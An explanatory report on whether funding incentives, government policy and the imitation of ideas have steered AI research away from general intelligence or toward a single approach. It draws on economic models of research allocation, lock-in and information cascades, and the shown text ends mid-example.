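# How money, governments and the spread of ideas decide which AI capabilities are developed

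## The claim that general AI was neglected, and the terms needed to judge it

The direction of artificial intelligence (AI) research is how funders and researchers divide their effort among possible lines of work, as distinct from their total effort. Companies and investors influence it through what they expect to sell, governments through grants, contracts and rules, and researchers through the ideas they pick up from one another. For decades a minority of AI researchers complained that these influences had pulled the field away from its founding aim, a machine with general intelligence, towards programs that each did one thing well. More recently, some of the same people have complained that money and attention are concentrated on a single kind of general system.

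### The complaint

Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, named minimal funding as one of the reasons nobody had built it. Voss, another veteran of AGI research, made the same complaint at more length with Jovanović in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). They wrote that focused AGI development "has not been well funded or promoted", and that only a tiny number of the tens of thousands of AI researchers worked on it directly. They gave no budgets and did not say how many researchers they meant by "tiny".

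Kristinn Thórisson's version of the claim has little to do with money. *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, a position paper by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson from about 2014, argues that AI and cognitive science began as two halves of one project, building minds and studying them, and that each had since "greatly narrowed its focus". According to the paper, the problems turned out to be hard, and the mainstream of both fields drifted to goals that looked manageable. AI went back to computer science and took over its procedure, which is to define the problem as a function from inputs to outputs, find an algorithm that computes the function, and implement it. Cognitive science went back to human psychology. As evidence, the paper cites a leading textbook, which praised AI for building on existing theories and showing relevance to real applications, and the Cognitive Science Society's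 homepage, which gave the society's goal as understanding the human mind and did not mention minds in general. These sources are decent evidence of the two fields' stated aims, but not of who funded what.

Erik Larson blamed profit. In the chapter *The End of Science?* of a 2021 book on the myth of AI, he revived a worry of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in the early 1950s about "megabuck science", meaning research controlled by the US Department of Defense and large corporations. Nobody can predict which new ideas will pay off, and their value becomes clear only much later, so investing early in any idea looks like a bad bet to a firm that needs a return. Larson concluded that as a few big companies took over the web they would "skew work on AI toward narrow applications on the profit curve". As proof he contrasted the small investment in paths to AGI with the effort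 spent on getting neural networks to play games, but he gave no figures either.

So the three agree about the outcome but disagree about its cause. The disagreement matters because, if Thórisson and his colleagues were right about the field's habits, a larger budget might only have funded more work on narrow AI.

### Narrow, general-purpose, AGI

A narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A general-purpose system handles many different tasks without being rebuilt for each one. An early example is Gato, which the Alphabet subsidiary DeepMind announced in 2022. According to Undark's *The Long Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Gato could perform over 600 tasks, including controlling a robot and captioning images. IBM's *What is artificial general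 intelligence (AGI)?* uses "narrow AI" more broadly, for nearly all current AI. That usage leaves no separate term for systems like Gato, which are far broader than Deep Blue but far short of a human mind, so this report calls them "general-purpose".

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as captioning images, as distinct from the product in which a company sells it, such as a phone app that reads the captions aloud to blind users. Capabilities belong to particular systems, not to the firms that own those systems. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model produced the proposed proof, and the public model GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) uses this case to warn against crediting one system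 with what another did.

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. Few people noticed the phrase. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad, human-level abilities. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions and Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Voss and Jovanović credit the term jointly to three of the book's authors, Goertzel, Legg and Voss. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but Wang and colleagues cite it as 2007.

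The rejected title shows that the term was meant as a criticism of other AI research, since calling one's own work real AI implies that everyone else's is something less. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* likewise traces the term's popularity to computer scientists frustrated by how their field had narrowed. The term developed alongside that complaint, which is one reason to be careful with it.

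Another reason is that people mean different things by general AI. Goertzel conceded that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means. Undark's account emphasized learning, saying that an AGI would not need huge amounts of data to pick up a task. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Hanna and Bender (2025) quote that definition in *The Myth of AGI* and argue that such definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. Whether or not they are right, the definitions differ enough that a system could meet OpenAI's standard and fail Undark's.

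### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that the field neglected "general AI" may be making any of three claims, and it helps to give each a name.

The *aim claim* is that funders and researchers neglected the goal of general intelligence. Goertzel and Thórisson made this claim, and for a long time most people in the field described it the same way. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found that most AI research and development was narrow, with some projects dedicated to AGI.

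In the year Larson's book came out, Fortune (2021) reported that the boom was in narrow AI, but also that Alphabet had put billions into DeepMind and Microsoft $1 billion into OpenAI, both of which had AGI as their stated goal. Those sums are hard to reconcile with Larson's remark about how little went to exploring paths to AGI, unless they don't count as spending on AGI, and the critics decided that they don't. Voss and Jovanović wrote that DeepMind worked on AGI only "nominally". They counted work only if it formed an identified step in a detailed plan for reaching AGI, and they held that research on generative AI fails this test. Larson's example of game-playing research is open to the same dispute, since much of the best-known work came from DeepMind, which regarded it as a step towards general intelligence. Spending on AGI by 2021 therefore comes to billions if it is counted by developers'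 declared aims, but almost nothing if it is counted by the critics' theories of intelligence. The remaining disagreement is about which research leads to AGI, and it is covered under the next heading.

The *route claim* is that the field neglects alternatives to the dominant approach to general intelligence, meaning the method that takes most of the money and attention at a given time. In 2026 that approach is the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text. Goertzel told Fast Company Middle East that the commercial industry "is just betting everything on copying GPT", OpenAI's family of LLMs, and called this a waste of resources because the copies all do about the same thing. According to NYU's (2026) summary of an interview with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, he warned that the emphasis on LLMs risks stalling the development of genuinely intelligent systems.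 François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, which runs tests of how well AI systems learn new skills, went further and said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark repeated in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

None of this supports the aim claim, because a critic who says that the industry has taken the wrong approach to AGI accepts that it is trying to build AGI. Other approaches are also being pursued. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that LeCun had left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves, at a start-up called AMI. Whether such ventures get enough resources is a question about amounts rather than aims.

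The *profit claim* is that funders favour abilities that sell over abilities that would do more good. Larson conflated this with the aim claim by assuming that profitable AI must be narrow. OpenAI's definition of AGI shows why that assumption is doubtful. If a general system could do most economically valuable work, profit is a reason to build one. The profit claim can still be true, because a company with a general-purpose system has to choose which abilities to improve. It might spend heavily on improving the system's ability to write software, which firms pay for, and very little on its ability to advise farmers in a language whose speakers are few and poor.

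Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. If archives show that a research agency cancelled its most general projects and paid for specialised ones, that supports the aim claim for those years, but it doesn't show whether anyone neglects the alternatives to LLMs today. If papers increasingly concentrate on LLMs, that supports the route claim, but researchers may still be pursuing general intelligence more than ever. And a finding that developers work hardest on whatever customers pay for wouldn't show whether they use one dominant approach or many.

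The strongest public AI systems of late 2026 are general-purpose, so the aim claim is now mainly historical. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is a single model that testers have scored on reasoning, computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. AGI Society lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the model qualifies as AGI. Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA said much the same. Neither defined the term, and AGI Society points out that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Whether or not the label fits, nobody could now say that the field has forgotten its aim. Goertzel himself, in *The Depth-Psychology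 of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), described the technology as close enough to human-level generality to worry senators and stock markets.

### What would count as neglect

Markets, governments and the spread of ideas could each produce any of the three patterns. Larson's argument is about markets, and Wiener's was about both markets and governments. Voss and Jovanović add pressures from within research. Academics need to publish, and most groups would rather beat an existing benchmark (a shared test on which researchers score and compare AI systems) than replace it with a better one. Even a team that sets out to build AGI tends to write its own solutions into the program to get a quick result, which Voss and Jovanović call "the Narrow AI trap". Goertzel's remark that "everyone wants to double and triple down on what worked" describes imitation. Some scholars study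 imitation through memetics, which treats ideas as things that people copy, vary and select, by analogy with genes. In practice these forces overlap. For example, a good benchmark score impresses both other researchers and investors.

If one of these forces leaves a line of work with very little money, that alone does not prove the work was neglected. Funders give nothing to perpetual-motion machines, for example, and nobody calls them neglected. Calling work neglected implies that funding it would have produced something worth having, and more than the same money produced where it was actually spent. Judging that claim requires estimating what the work would have achieved with funding, which nobody was able to observe.

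The critics' own writings show how hard the claim of neglect is to judge. Voss and Jovanović favour cognitive architectures, designs that try to combine memory, learning, reasoning and the other functions of a mind in one system. Such projects have run for decades, and by their account none has shown enough commercial promise to attract wide adoption or much funding. They also say the existing ones are too modular, inefficient and short of a deep theory of learning. These faults may have caused the disappointing results, or the disappointing results may have kept away the money needed to fix the faults. The paper's short answer to its title is that no project has yet combined the right theory with adequate money. No failure could count against that answer, since one can say of any project that fell short that it lacked one or the other. Chollet's figure of five to ten years has a similar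 weakness, because it compares the actual world with one in which OpenAI acted differently, and nobody can observe that second world.

Confident judgements about which approaches won't work have also proved unreliable. Larson called deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, "clearly" a dead end on the way to AGI. Within five years deep learning had produced the general-purpose systems described above. Larson could reply that they still aren't AGI, and on some definitions he'd be right. But a funder who had taken his advice in 2021 would have missed the field's largest gain in breadth so far. Deep learning's success doesn't show that the other approaches would have failed.

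Money spent on LLMs, the dominant approach, may also help rival approaches, so it is not entirely lost to them. Voss and Jovanović expected LLMs to be extremely valuable for supplying general knowledge to the kind of system they wanted to build. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel denies that ChatGPT was ever an architecture for AGI, but allows that transformers, the type of neural network behind it, may be a key component of one.

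Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the claim. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which profit-seeking funders would put too much into one direction, but not whether those conditions hold in AI. Historical records show what agencies and companies paid for and sometimes the reasons officials gave, including for the general-AI projects of earlier decades. Investment records can measure the recent turn to general-purpose models, though a company's accounts seldom separate one research approach from another. Counts of papers measure how many topics the field covers, and citations show whose ideas spread, but both miss work that firms don't publish. Surveys show what researchers believe, and systematic coding of their papers shows what they write that they value, but these may not be what motivates them.

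Natural experiments come closest to the missing comparison. When an event outside the researchers' control changes funding or demand for some groups but not for similar ones, the unaffected groups can be used to estimate what would have happened to the others without the change. These studies provide evidence only about changes of roughly the size that occurred. They can't show what a rival to deep learning would have achieved with deep learning's budget, because no rival has ever received that much.

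## Economic theory: why funders favour some research directions

Most economic theories of research begin with a gap between what an invention is worth to society and what it earns for whoever paid for it. If the gap were equally wide for all research, firms would do too little of it but would divide it sensibly between lines of work. Firms choose the wrong mix of research when the gap is wider for some lines of work than for others, and economists have found several reasons why it might be.

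### Basic research

The classic example, from Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962, is basic research, which is done without a specific application in mind. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes Nelson's remark that successful projects of this kind "very often have practical value in many fields". A firm that sells in only one of those fields pays for all of the research but can use only part of the result.

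Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect too little research of any kind. First, research is risky, and nobody will insure a firm against failing to invent something, because an insured firm would have less reason to try. Second, research produces information, which leaks to rivals. If a laboratory finds that a metal withstands great heat, a rival may test chemically related metals, and no workable patent law could make the rival pay for the hint. Third, information costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a thousand do, so society gains most when everybody can use it free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Leakage hurts basic research most, since its results serve only as a starting point for other people's research.

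Arrow also suspected, more tentatively, that firms are biased against major inventions. Suppose a product costs 60 to make and sells for 60, and the number of units sold is 100 minus the price, or 40. An inventor who cuts the cost to 50 can charge manufacturers a royalty of 10 per unit. The price stays at 60, the inventor earns 400, and nobody else gains. An inventor who cuts the cost to 10 earns the most by letting the price fall to 55. The royalty is then 45 on each of 45 units, or 2,025 in total. But buyers also gain about 210, which the inventor can't collect. A major invention can therefore lose money for its inventor even if it is worth slightly more than it costs, which can't happen with the minor one.

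Long-range work on general intelligence fits the description of basic research, so the theory gives some support to the complaint that nobody would pay for it. But the theory would equally support that complaint from every other basic field, including the mathematics behind narrow systems, and it doesn't imply that governments would choose better. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't seek profit, would have to finance research, but he also cited the economist C. J. Hitch's view that governments have their own bias against risky inventions. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his argument. He acknowledged that he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent the results of basic research, and he had come to think it simplistic to explain university science only as a response to what markets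 do badly.

### Alternatives whose market has not opened

In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2011) compared research on a technology that people already buy with research on an alternative that they will want later, using petrol and electric cars as his example.

An engineer who improves the petrol car can sell the improvement at once and earn money until somebody betters it, but one who improves the electric car earns nothing until buyers want electric cars. By then, somebody else has probably built on that work to make a better version, and takes the revenue. Society still benefits from the first engineer's work, but that engineer goes unpaid. A patent gives little protection, because it expires after 20 years and the inventor of a large enough improvement owes no royalties on earlier versions.

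A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the market for the alternative opens at a rate of 0.1 a year, an average wait of ten years, and somebody supersedes the latest version at a rate of 0.4 a year, or about every two and a half years. The inventor gets paid only if the market opens first, which has a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. If having the best version at that moment is worth 100 and interest is 5% a year, the invention is worth 100 × 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.05) to its inventor today, or about 18. Society benefits whoever owns the best version, so the replacement rate drops out and the invention's value to society is 100 × 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or about 67. A project costing 30 would therefore be well worth doing, but no private backer would fund it.

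Acemoglu's own two-period example shows what this does to the division of effort. A scientist spends a share x of the available time on the current technology and the rest on the alternative, and h(x) is the chance of success that a share x buys. In the second period the alternative replaces the current technology with probability p, and somebody else improves on the scientist's invention with probability v. The scientist does best where

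h′(x) × [1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x) × p(1 − v).

Here h′ is the gain from a little more time. The 1 on the left represents the immediate sale, which the alternative lacks. As v approaches 1, the right-hand side falls to zero and the scientist abandons the alternative. A planner who maximised total output would add the value of other people's later improvements to both sides.

Suppose p is 0.5, each improvement raises quality by 20%, and the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent. When v is 0.5, the scientist spends about 4% of the time on the alternative, while the planner would spend 11%. When v is 0.9, the scientist's share falls to 0.2% and the planner's rises to 12%. Faster progress therefore makes the misallocation worse, which is a reason to take the argument seriously in a field as fast-moving as AI.

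In Acemoglu's full model, which has many scientists and many products, every scientist works on the current technology. He calls this too little diversity only if a switch to the alternative is likely enough. If electric cars had never found buyers, researchers would have been right to ignore them. He also warns against arguing from hindsight, since several cases in which more diverse research would have turned out better don't establish that it was the better choice at the time. The same warning applies to citing deep learning's unpopular years as proof that it was neglected.

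Acemoglu's remedy is a varied population of researchers. Some are better at unfashionable work, some are more optimistic about its market, and some just prefer it. He says this "nerdy" indifference to profit corrects part of the error. The remedy becomes less effective the more researchers copy one another.

Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, rebuilt the model in a simpler form. In his version, inventions come more easily on the alternative because fewer people have worked on it, and only other work on the alternative can supersede them. In Acemoglu's model, progress on the current technology also improves the alternative without any work on it, which erases the early inventor's lead. If the rates are the same as before and inventing is three times as easy on the alternative, Kortum's formula has firms putting 12.5% of research into it. The planner would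 put all research into it, to be ready when the market opens. The market therefore diversifies while the planner concentrates, which is the reverse of Acemoglu's result, although the alternative gets too little research in both models.

Kortum also doubted that fear of being superseded keeps people away. He guessed that electric cars were poor because batteries were poor, and that better batteries needed a large, talented group of people learning from one another. More researchers would then attract others, at least up to a point, and the problem would be the lack of a critical mass. He admitted that this was speculation, but if he is right, a funder who spreads small grants across unfashionable approaches to AI will get little for the money and would do better to build one large group.

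### Crowding and racing

In Acemoglu's model, inventors neglect the alternative because they can't collect what it is worth. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) removes that obstacle by assuming that whoever solves a problem receives its full social value, and still finds that researchers choose the wrong areas to work on.

Their smallest example has two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. If one is already working on the more valuable problem, adding the second raises the chance of a solution by only 1/8, which is worth 0.375 to society. But if the problem is solved, each is equally likely to win the reward, so the newcomer expects half of 1/2 × 3, or 0.75. The extra 0.375 comes out of the colleague's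 expected reward. Working on the lesser problem would also be worth 0.375 to society, but the newcomer would expect to earn only 0.375. The newcomer therefore does better by joining the colleague, even though society gains the same either way.

If there is a second period, in which both researchers can work on whatever is still unsolved, splitting up becomes better for society, with an expected total of about 2.55 against 2.50. This is because a valuable problem left unsolved in the first period can still be solved in the second. Both researchers nevertheless work on the valuable problem immediately.

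The loss in this example is tiny. For one standard distribution of problem values, however, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculated that the best allocation would produce up to about 20% more value than the market's. They think the losses from solving good problems too soon could be far larger, though their figures are rough estimates. Patents can't help, because a patent grants rights over a solution and nobody owns an unsolved problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidies for the less profitable or less feasible lines of research.

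Researchers in this model choose problems by the expected return on their time, so they may crowd into easy problems of modest value. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, describe firms racing to discover easy but less valuable things. Suppose two firms can each pursue an easy project that takes one year and is worth 10, or a hard one that takes two years and is worth 18, and whoever finishes a project first takes the whole market. If both choose the hard project, each has an even chance of winning and expects 9. Either could do better by switching to the easy one and collecting 10 for certain. The other must then switch too or get nothing, and once both are on the easy project, each expects only 5. Zeira, in *Innovations, Patent Races and Endogenous Growth*, similarly found that too many researchers look for easy innovations and too few for difficult ones.

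But Bryan and Lemus also found an opposite force, which leads firms to take on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. A firm will prefer a hard invention worth 40, of which it keeps 30, to an easy one worth 100, of which it keeps 10. To correct both errors, a government would have to know about inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes reward only actual inventions, so they can lead to the right amount of research but in the wrong directions. According to an earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted, such policies may even do worse than leaving firms alone.

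These economists therefore disagree about whether markets are too cautious. Arrow thought they were, and in Acemoglu's model firms stick too closely to what sells now. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers go wherever returns are highest. During a boom that could be the most ambitious project in the field, and the market then puts too much effort into it too early. Bryan and Lemus find that markets can err in either direction. By 2021 Alphabet and Microsoft had put billions into developers of AGI, which is hard to explain if firms are simply timid. Arrow did allow for such cases, noting that a large corporation with many projects, each small beside its revenue, "acts as its own insurance company". The investments also fit easily with Hopenhayn and Squintani's theory.

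### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

All these models treat a technology's quality as separate from its popularity. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, instead studied technologies that improve because people use them. In his model, adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each adoption makes the chosen technology more attractive to the next person.

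At first, each adopter chooses the technology they naturally prefer, so one technology's lead over the other changes at random, like a running tally of coin tosses. Eventually one gets far enough ahead that even people who naturally prefer its rival choose it, and every later choice widens the gap. If a lead of ten is enough to change people's minds, and each adopter is equally likely to prefer either technology, a lead of that size appears after 100 adopters on average, and nobody can predict which technology will have it.

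Arthur called the result lock-in. More generally, an approach is locked in when it stays dominant because so much has been built around it, whatever its merits. The winner can be the worse technology. Suppose A starts with a payoff of 10 and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 and gains 2. The first adopter chooses A, which raises its payoff to 11 while B's stays at 8, so every later adopter chooses A too. After 100 adoptions, A's payoff is 110, but B's would have been 208 if people had adopted it instead. A small subsidy for B could have changed the first adopter's choice, but it would be too small to change the hundredth's. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur added that people who try to predict what others will adopt can make lock-in more likely.

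Arthur's historical example was the car engine. He thought petrol engines gained their decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs happened to be better than the steam designs of the time. Manufacturers switched, and steam never got the same development. He cited a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam engine could match a conventional one on weight and fuel cost, but he advised caution about such engineering claims. He was right to, since a design study seventy years later can't show how well steam cars would have sold.

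The best-known version of this idea in AI research is the "hardware lottery", Hooker's (2020) term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning benefited from graphics chips in this way, and today the chips suit deep learning. According to the chip-design blog Computer Architecture Today, modern processors are exceptionally good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Hooker worries that trying anything else becomes more expensive as chips become more specialised.

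*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that designers may be optimising chips for transformers while neglecting text diffusion, an approach that refines a whole passage in steps instead of producing it word by word. It adds that the lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on what existing machines do well. Algorithms can in turn influence which chips are made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would help create a market for those chips.

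Evaluation can have a similar effect. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a class of models that wins recognition gets more follow-up research and tuning, which improve its results and seem to confirm that it deserved the recognition. This is Arthur's mechanism with researchers in place of buyers. A higher score for the dominant approach is therefore weak evidence about what an equally well-tuned rival would have scored.

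None of these papers measures how often the hardware lottery has led researchers to choose a worse idea. An algorithm that runs ten times faster on the chips people own is also the better one to use today. Any loss would come from failing to build a better combination of algorithm and chip.

### When it pays to build a general system

Building a general-purpose system has a large fixed cost, which its owner can spread over every market the system serves. Suppose there are 40 markets and a specialised tool for each costs 5 units, or 200 in all. A general system that costs 150 would be cheaper than the specialised tools, even if there were only 31 markets, but one that costs 1,000 would not be cheaper even with all 40.

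General systems are often worse than a specialised tool at any one job, and buyers pay less for them. If the lower quality costs the seller 1 unit in each market, the general system's full cost rises from 150 to 190 and it still wins. If it costs 2 units in each, the full cost is 230 and the specialised tools win. In symbols, the general system wins when

F < N × (s − d),

where F is its fixed cost, N the number of markets, s the cost of a specialised tool and d the loss from lower quality. If training on many tasks makes the system better at each of them, d is negative and the general system wins more easily.

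The formula leaves out markets too small to justify a tool of their own. Nobody will spend 5 units on a tool for a market worth 3, but the owner of a general system can serve that market at almost no extra cost. Sixty such markets would add 180 units of value, enough to justify a general system that costs 300 and would not be worth building for the original 40 markets alone.

If the cost of a general system falls from 1,000 to 150, firms that had good reason to build 40 separate tools now have good reason to stop, even if nobody's attitude to general intelligence has changed. The long dominance of narrow AI is therefore not in itself evidence that funders neglected general AI. But firms may have neglected the research that brought the cost down. This was basic research in Nelson's sense, with benefits spread over many markets, and a firm in just one of the 40 would save at most 5 units by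 having a general system.

The firms most likely to pay for generality are therefore those that already sell in many markets or can sell access to firms that do. Nelson likewise predicted that a firm with a "broad technological base" would be more willing to fund basic research. Akcigit and colleagues tested this on French firms from 2000 to 2006 and found that those active in more industries devoted a larger share of their research to basic work. They fitted a model of the whole economy to the data and estimated that firms ignore 68% of the benefits that basic research brings to other industries, and that firms do too much applied research. An equal subsidy for all research would add to that excess. The best policy in their model covers 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research.

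A firm with many lines of business pays for basic research because it can use the results in whichever of them they turn out to be useful. The same reasoning applies equally well to general-purpose AI systems, although these differ from basic research and France in the early 2000s had no market for them. This would help explain why companies with search engines, office software and cloud services to improve became early backers of general AI.

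### The case for concentration

Crowding into one approach can also be the right thing to do. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that their result may fail under the assumptions of Bryan and Lemus's model, in which researchers switch between projects at no cost and don't duplicate one another's work. In that model, the best plan is to put everybody on the most valuable project and, once somebody succeeds, move everybody to the next. Kortum's point about critical mass also favours large groups. If LLMs are the best route to general intelligence, spending money on rival approaches for the sake of variety delays the result.

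Arrow argued that the number of research lines worth pursuing depends on how much is known about which will succeed. Little is known at the start of a research programme, so it makes sense to run many studies at once. As results come in, the less promising lines can be dropped. Concentrating on a few lines is therefore efficient when it follows the evidence. Defenders of LLMs can argue that this is what happened, since many approaches competed for decades and one of them produced systems of unmatched breadth. Critics can respond with Arthur's model, in which early results determine where effort goes, which in turn determines later results.

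I find no way to settle this from theory, but the costs of the two mistakes differ.

Continuing to fund a few alternatives to LLMs takes a small part of the total budget, whereas rebuilding a line of research after its researchers have left may take years. Even a funder who is fairly confident in LLMs therefore has reason to support some alternatives, provided that each group is large enough to make progress.

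### AI that replaces labour

Acemoglu also argues more broadly that markets steer technology towards the wrong uses as well as the wrong methods. In AI, he worries most about software that replaces workers when it could have made them more productive. Klinova's *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity* draws on Acemoglu's work with Pascual Restrepo and others to explain where this bias comes from.

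Tax partly explains why funders favour labour-saving technology. If a job costs 100 when a person does it and 105 when software does it, and the government adds 10 in tax to the wage but nothing to the software, the employer will buy the software even though it uses more resources to do the same work. Low interest rates also make machines and software cheaper to finance. Limits on immigration in ageing countries make labour-saving technology more profitable there, and the technology then spreads to poorer countries where many young people are looking for work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they displace workers without raising productivity much, and so create little new demand for labour elsewhere.

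Klinova adds that money is only part of the explanation. AI researchers have long measured success by whether a machine matches or beats a person, which leads them to develop substitutes for people even when nobody is paying for that work.

The argument supports the profit claim, and it applies to general-purpose systems as much as to narrow ones. It is hard to act on, however, because a funder who wanted to support only the helpful kind of AI would often be unable to identify it. Klinova concedes that the same self-driving technology can both put a driver out of work on an ordinary road and let people reach places too dangerous to drive to. Early research is even harder to classify, because nobody knows yet what others will build on it.

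### Assumptions that fit AI badly

Acemoglu assumes there are so many inventors that none expects to make the next improvement as well. But in AI, a handful of laboratories do much of the leading work. If one of them makes a third of all the improvements to some alternative, others supersede it at a rate of about 0.27 a year instead of 0.4, and its chance of still being ahead when the market opens rises from 20% to 27%. Concentrated industries may therefore neglect alternatives less than his model implies. But Arrow thought that a monopolist has another reason to hold back, because a new product would replace profits it already earns.

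Hopenhayn and Squintani assume a fixed number of researchers, so everyone who joins a popular line of research leaves another. In AI, a boom also draws in people and money from outside the field, so an unfashionable approach could lose much of its share of the field's people and money without losing any staff. Hopenhayn and Squintani expect their results to hold in less extreme cases. Still, a falling share is weaker evidence of harm when the total is growing.

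Arthur assumes that nobody owns the competing technologies and that adopters keep whatever they first choose. AI companies own their models and can cut prices to win users, which might help a newcomer overtake the leader or help the leader stay ahead. Many customers can also switch easily from one company's LLM to another's. Lock-in is more plausible in chips, software tools and the training of researchers, where switching is harder. Moving between LLMs doesn't reduce that lock-in, since the models run on the same kind of hardware.

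The assumption that people know the odds is the hardest to defend. Nelson came to believe that he and Arrow had been too ready to describe the uncertainty of research with neat probabilities, when in many cases the people involved "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded". The 20% in the example above depends on an estimate of when the alternative's market will open. Nobody could have estimated this reliably for deep learning in 2005 or can do so for world models now.

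## Theories of how ideas spread among researchers

Researchers who cannot estimate an approach's chances of success can still see what their colleagues have chosen and copy it. Theories from biology, economics and philosophy describe what happens to a field when many of its members do this. The theories differ on whether copying mostly spreads good methods or mostly entrenches early guesses.

### Memes and selection among ideas

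The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building arches. He proposed that memes evolve roughly as genes do, because people copy some more than others. His examples included scientific ideas, since a scientist who hears a good one repeats it to colleagues and students. A meme, such as an irritating tune, can spread without benefiting the people who carry it.

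David Hull, a philosopher of biology, argued in *Science as a Process* (1988) that science develops through a form of selection. Scientists pass on beliefs, methods and standards of evidence, and the scientists' own successes and failures determine which of these survive. Scientists want credit, which they get mainly when other people use their work. This gives them a selfish reason to make their work reliable and to check any claim it relies on. Critics objected that genes mutate blindly, whereas scientists invent ideas on purpose. Hull didn't think this ruled out selection, and animal breeding supports him, since breeders also choose on purpose.

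The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a harder problem in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He argued that one thing is a copy of another only if the original caused it, the two look alike, and the copy got from the original the information that makes them alike. Sperber compared a chain of people copying a meaningless scribble with a chain copying a five-pointed star. The scribble soon changes beyond recognition, but the star survives because each person recognises it and draws a star from general knowledge instead of copying the previous person's wobbly lines. Memeticists treated the stability of culture as proof of faithful copying, but Sperber replied that they had to explain that stability.

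The objection applies to research too. Two students prompted by the same paper on transformers may write nearly identical programs largely because they took the same courses and use the same software library. On this view, courses, libraries and chips explain the spread of transformers better than the ideas themselves do, which is close to Hooker's argument about hardware.

Researchers in memetics also never agreed on what counts as one meme. Deep learning, for example, could be one meme or thousands. The field's main journal closed in 2005, and most people who study cultural evolution now use models that don't require ideas to be copied faithfully.

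"Fashion" describes a rise in an idea's popularity, and "imitation" gives one reason for it. "Memetics" adds the claim that the mix of ideas in a field can change without anybody intending it or even changing their mind, because some ideas get passed on more often than others. Testing that claim requires measuring how readily an idea spreads separately from how good it is. The meme score, which tracks phrases from cited papers to the papers that cite them, is an attempt to measure how readily ideas spread, but not how good they are. Without such measurements, the plainer word "imitation" is just as informative as "memetics".

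### An information cascade, with numbers

Copying can mislead a field even when everyone in it reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens through information cascades, in which people see what others chose before them and sensibly ignore their own information.

Suppose researchers choose in turn between methods A and B, and nobody knows which is better. Each has a private hint, perhaps from a small pilot experiment, that is right 70% of the time. Each can see the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. A researcher whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own hint.

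Ana chooses first and follows her hint, so Ben can work out her hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he follows his own. If both chose A, Chloe knows that two hints favour A, so she chooses A even if her own hint favours B. The next researcher, Dev, therefore can't learn anything about her hint from her choice. He is in the same position as Chloe, so he also chooses A whatever his own hint is, and so does everyone after him.

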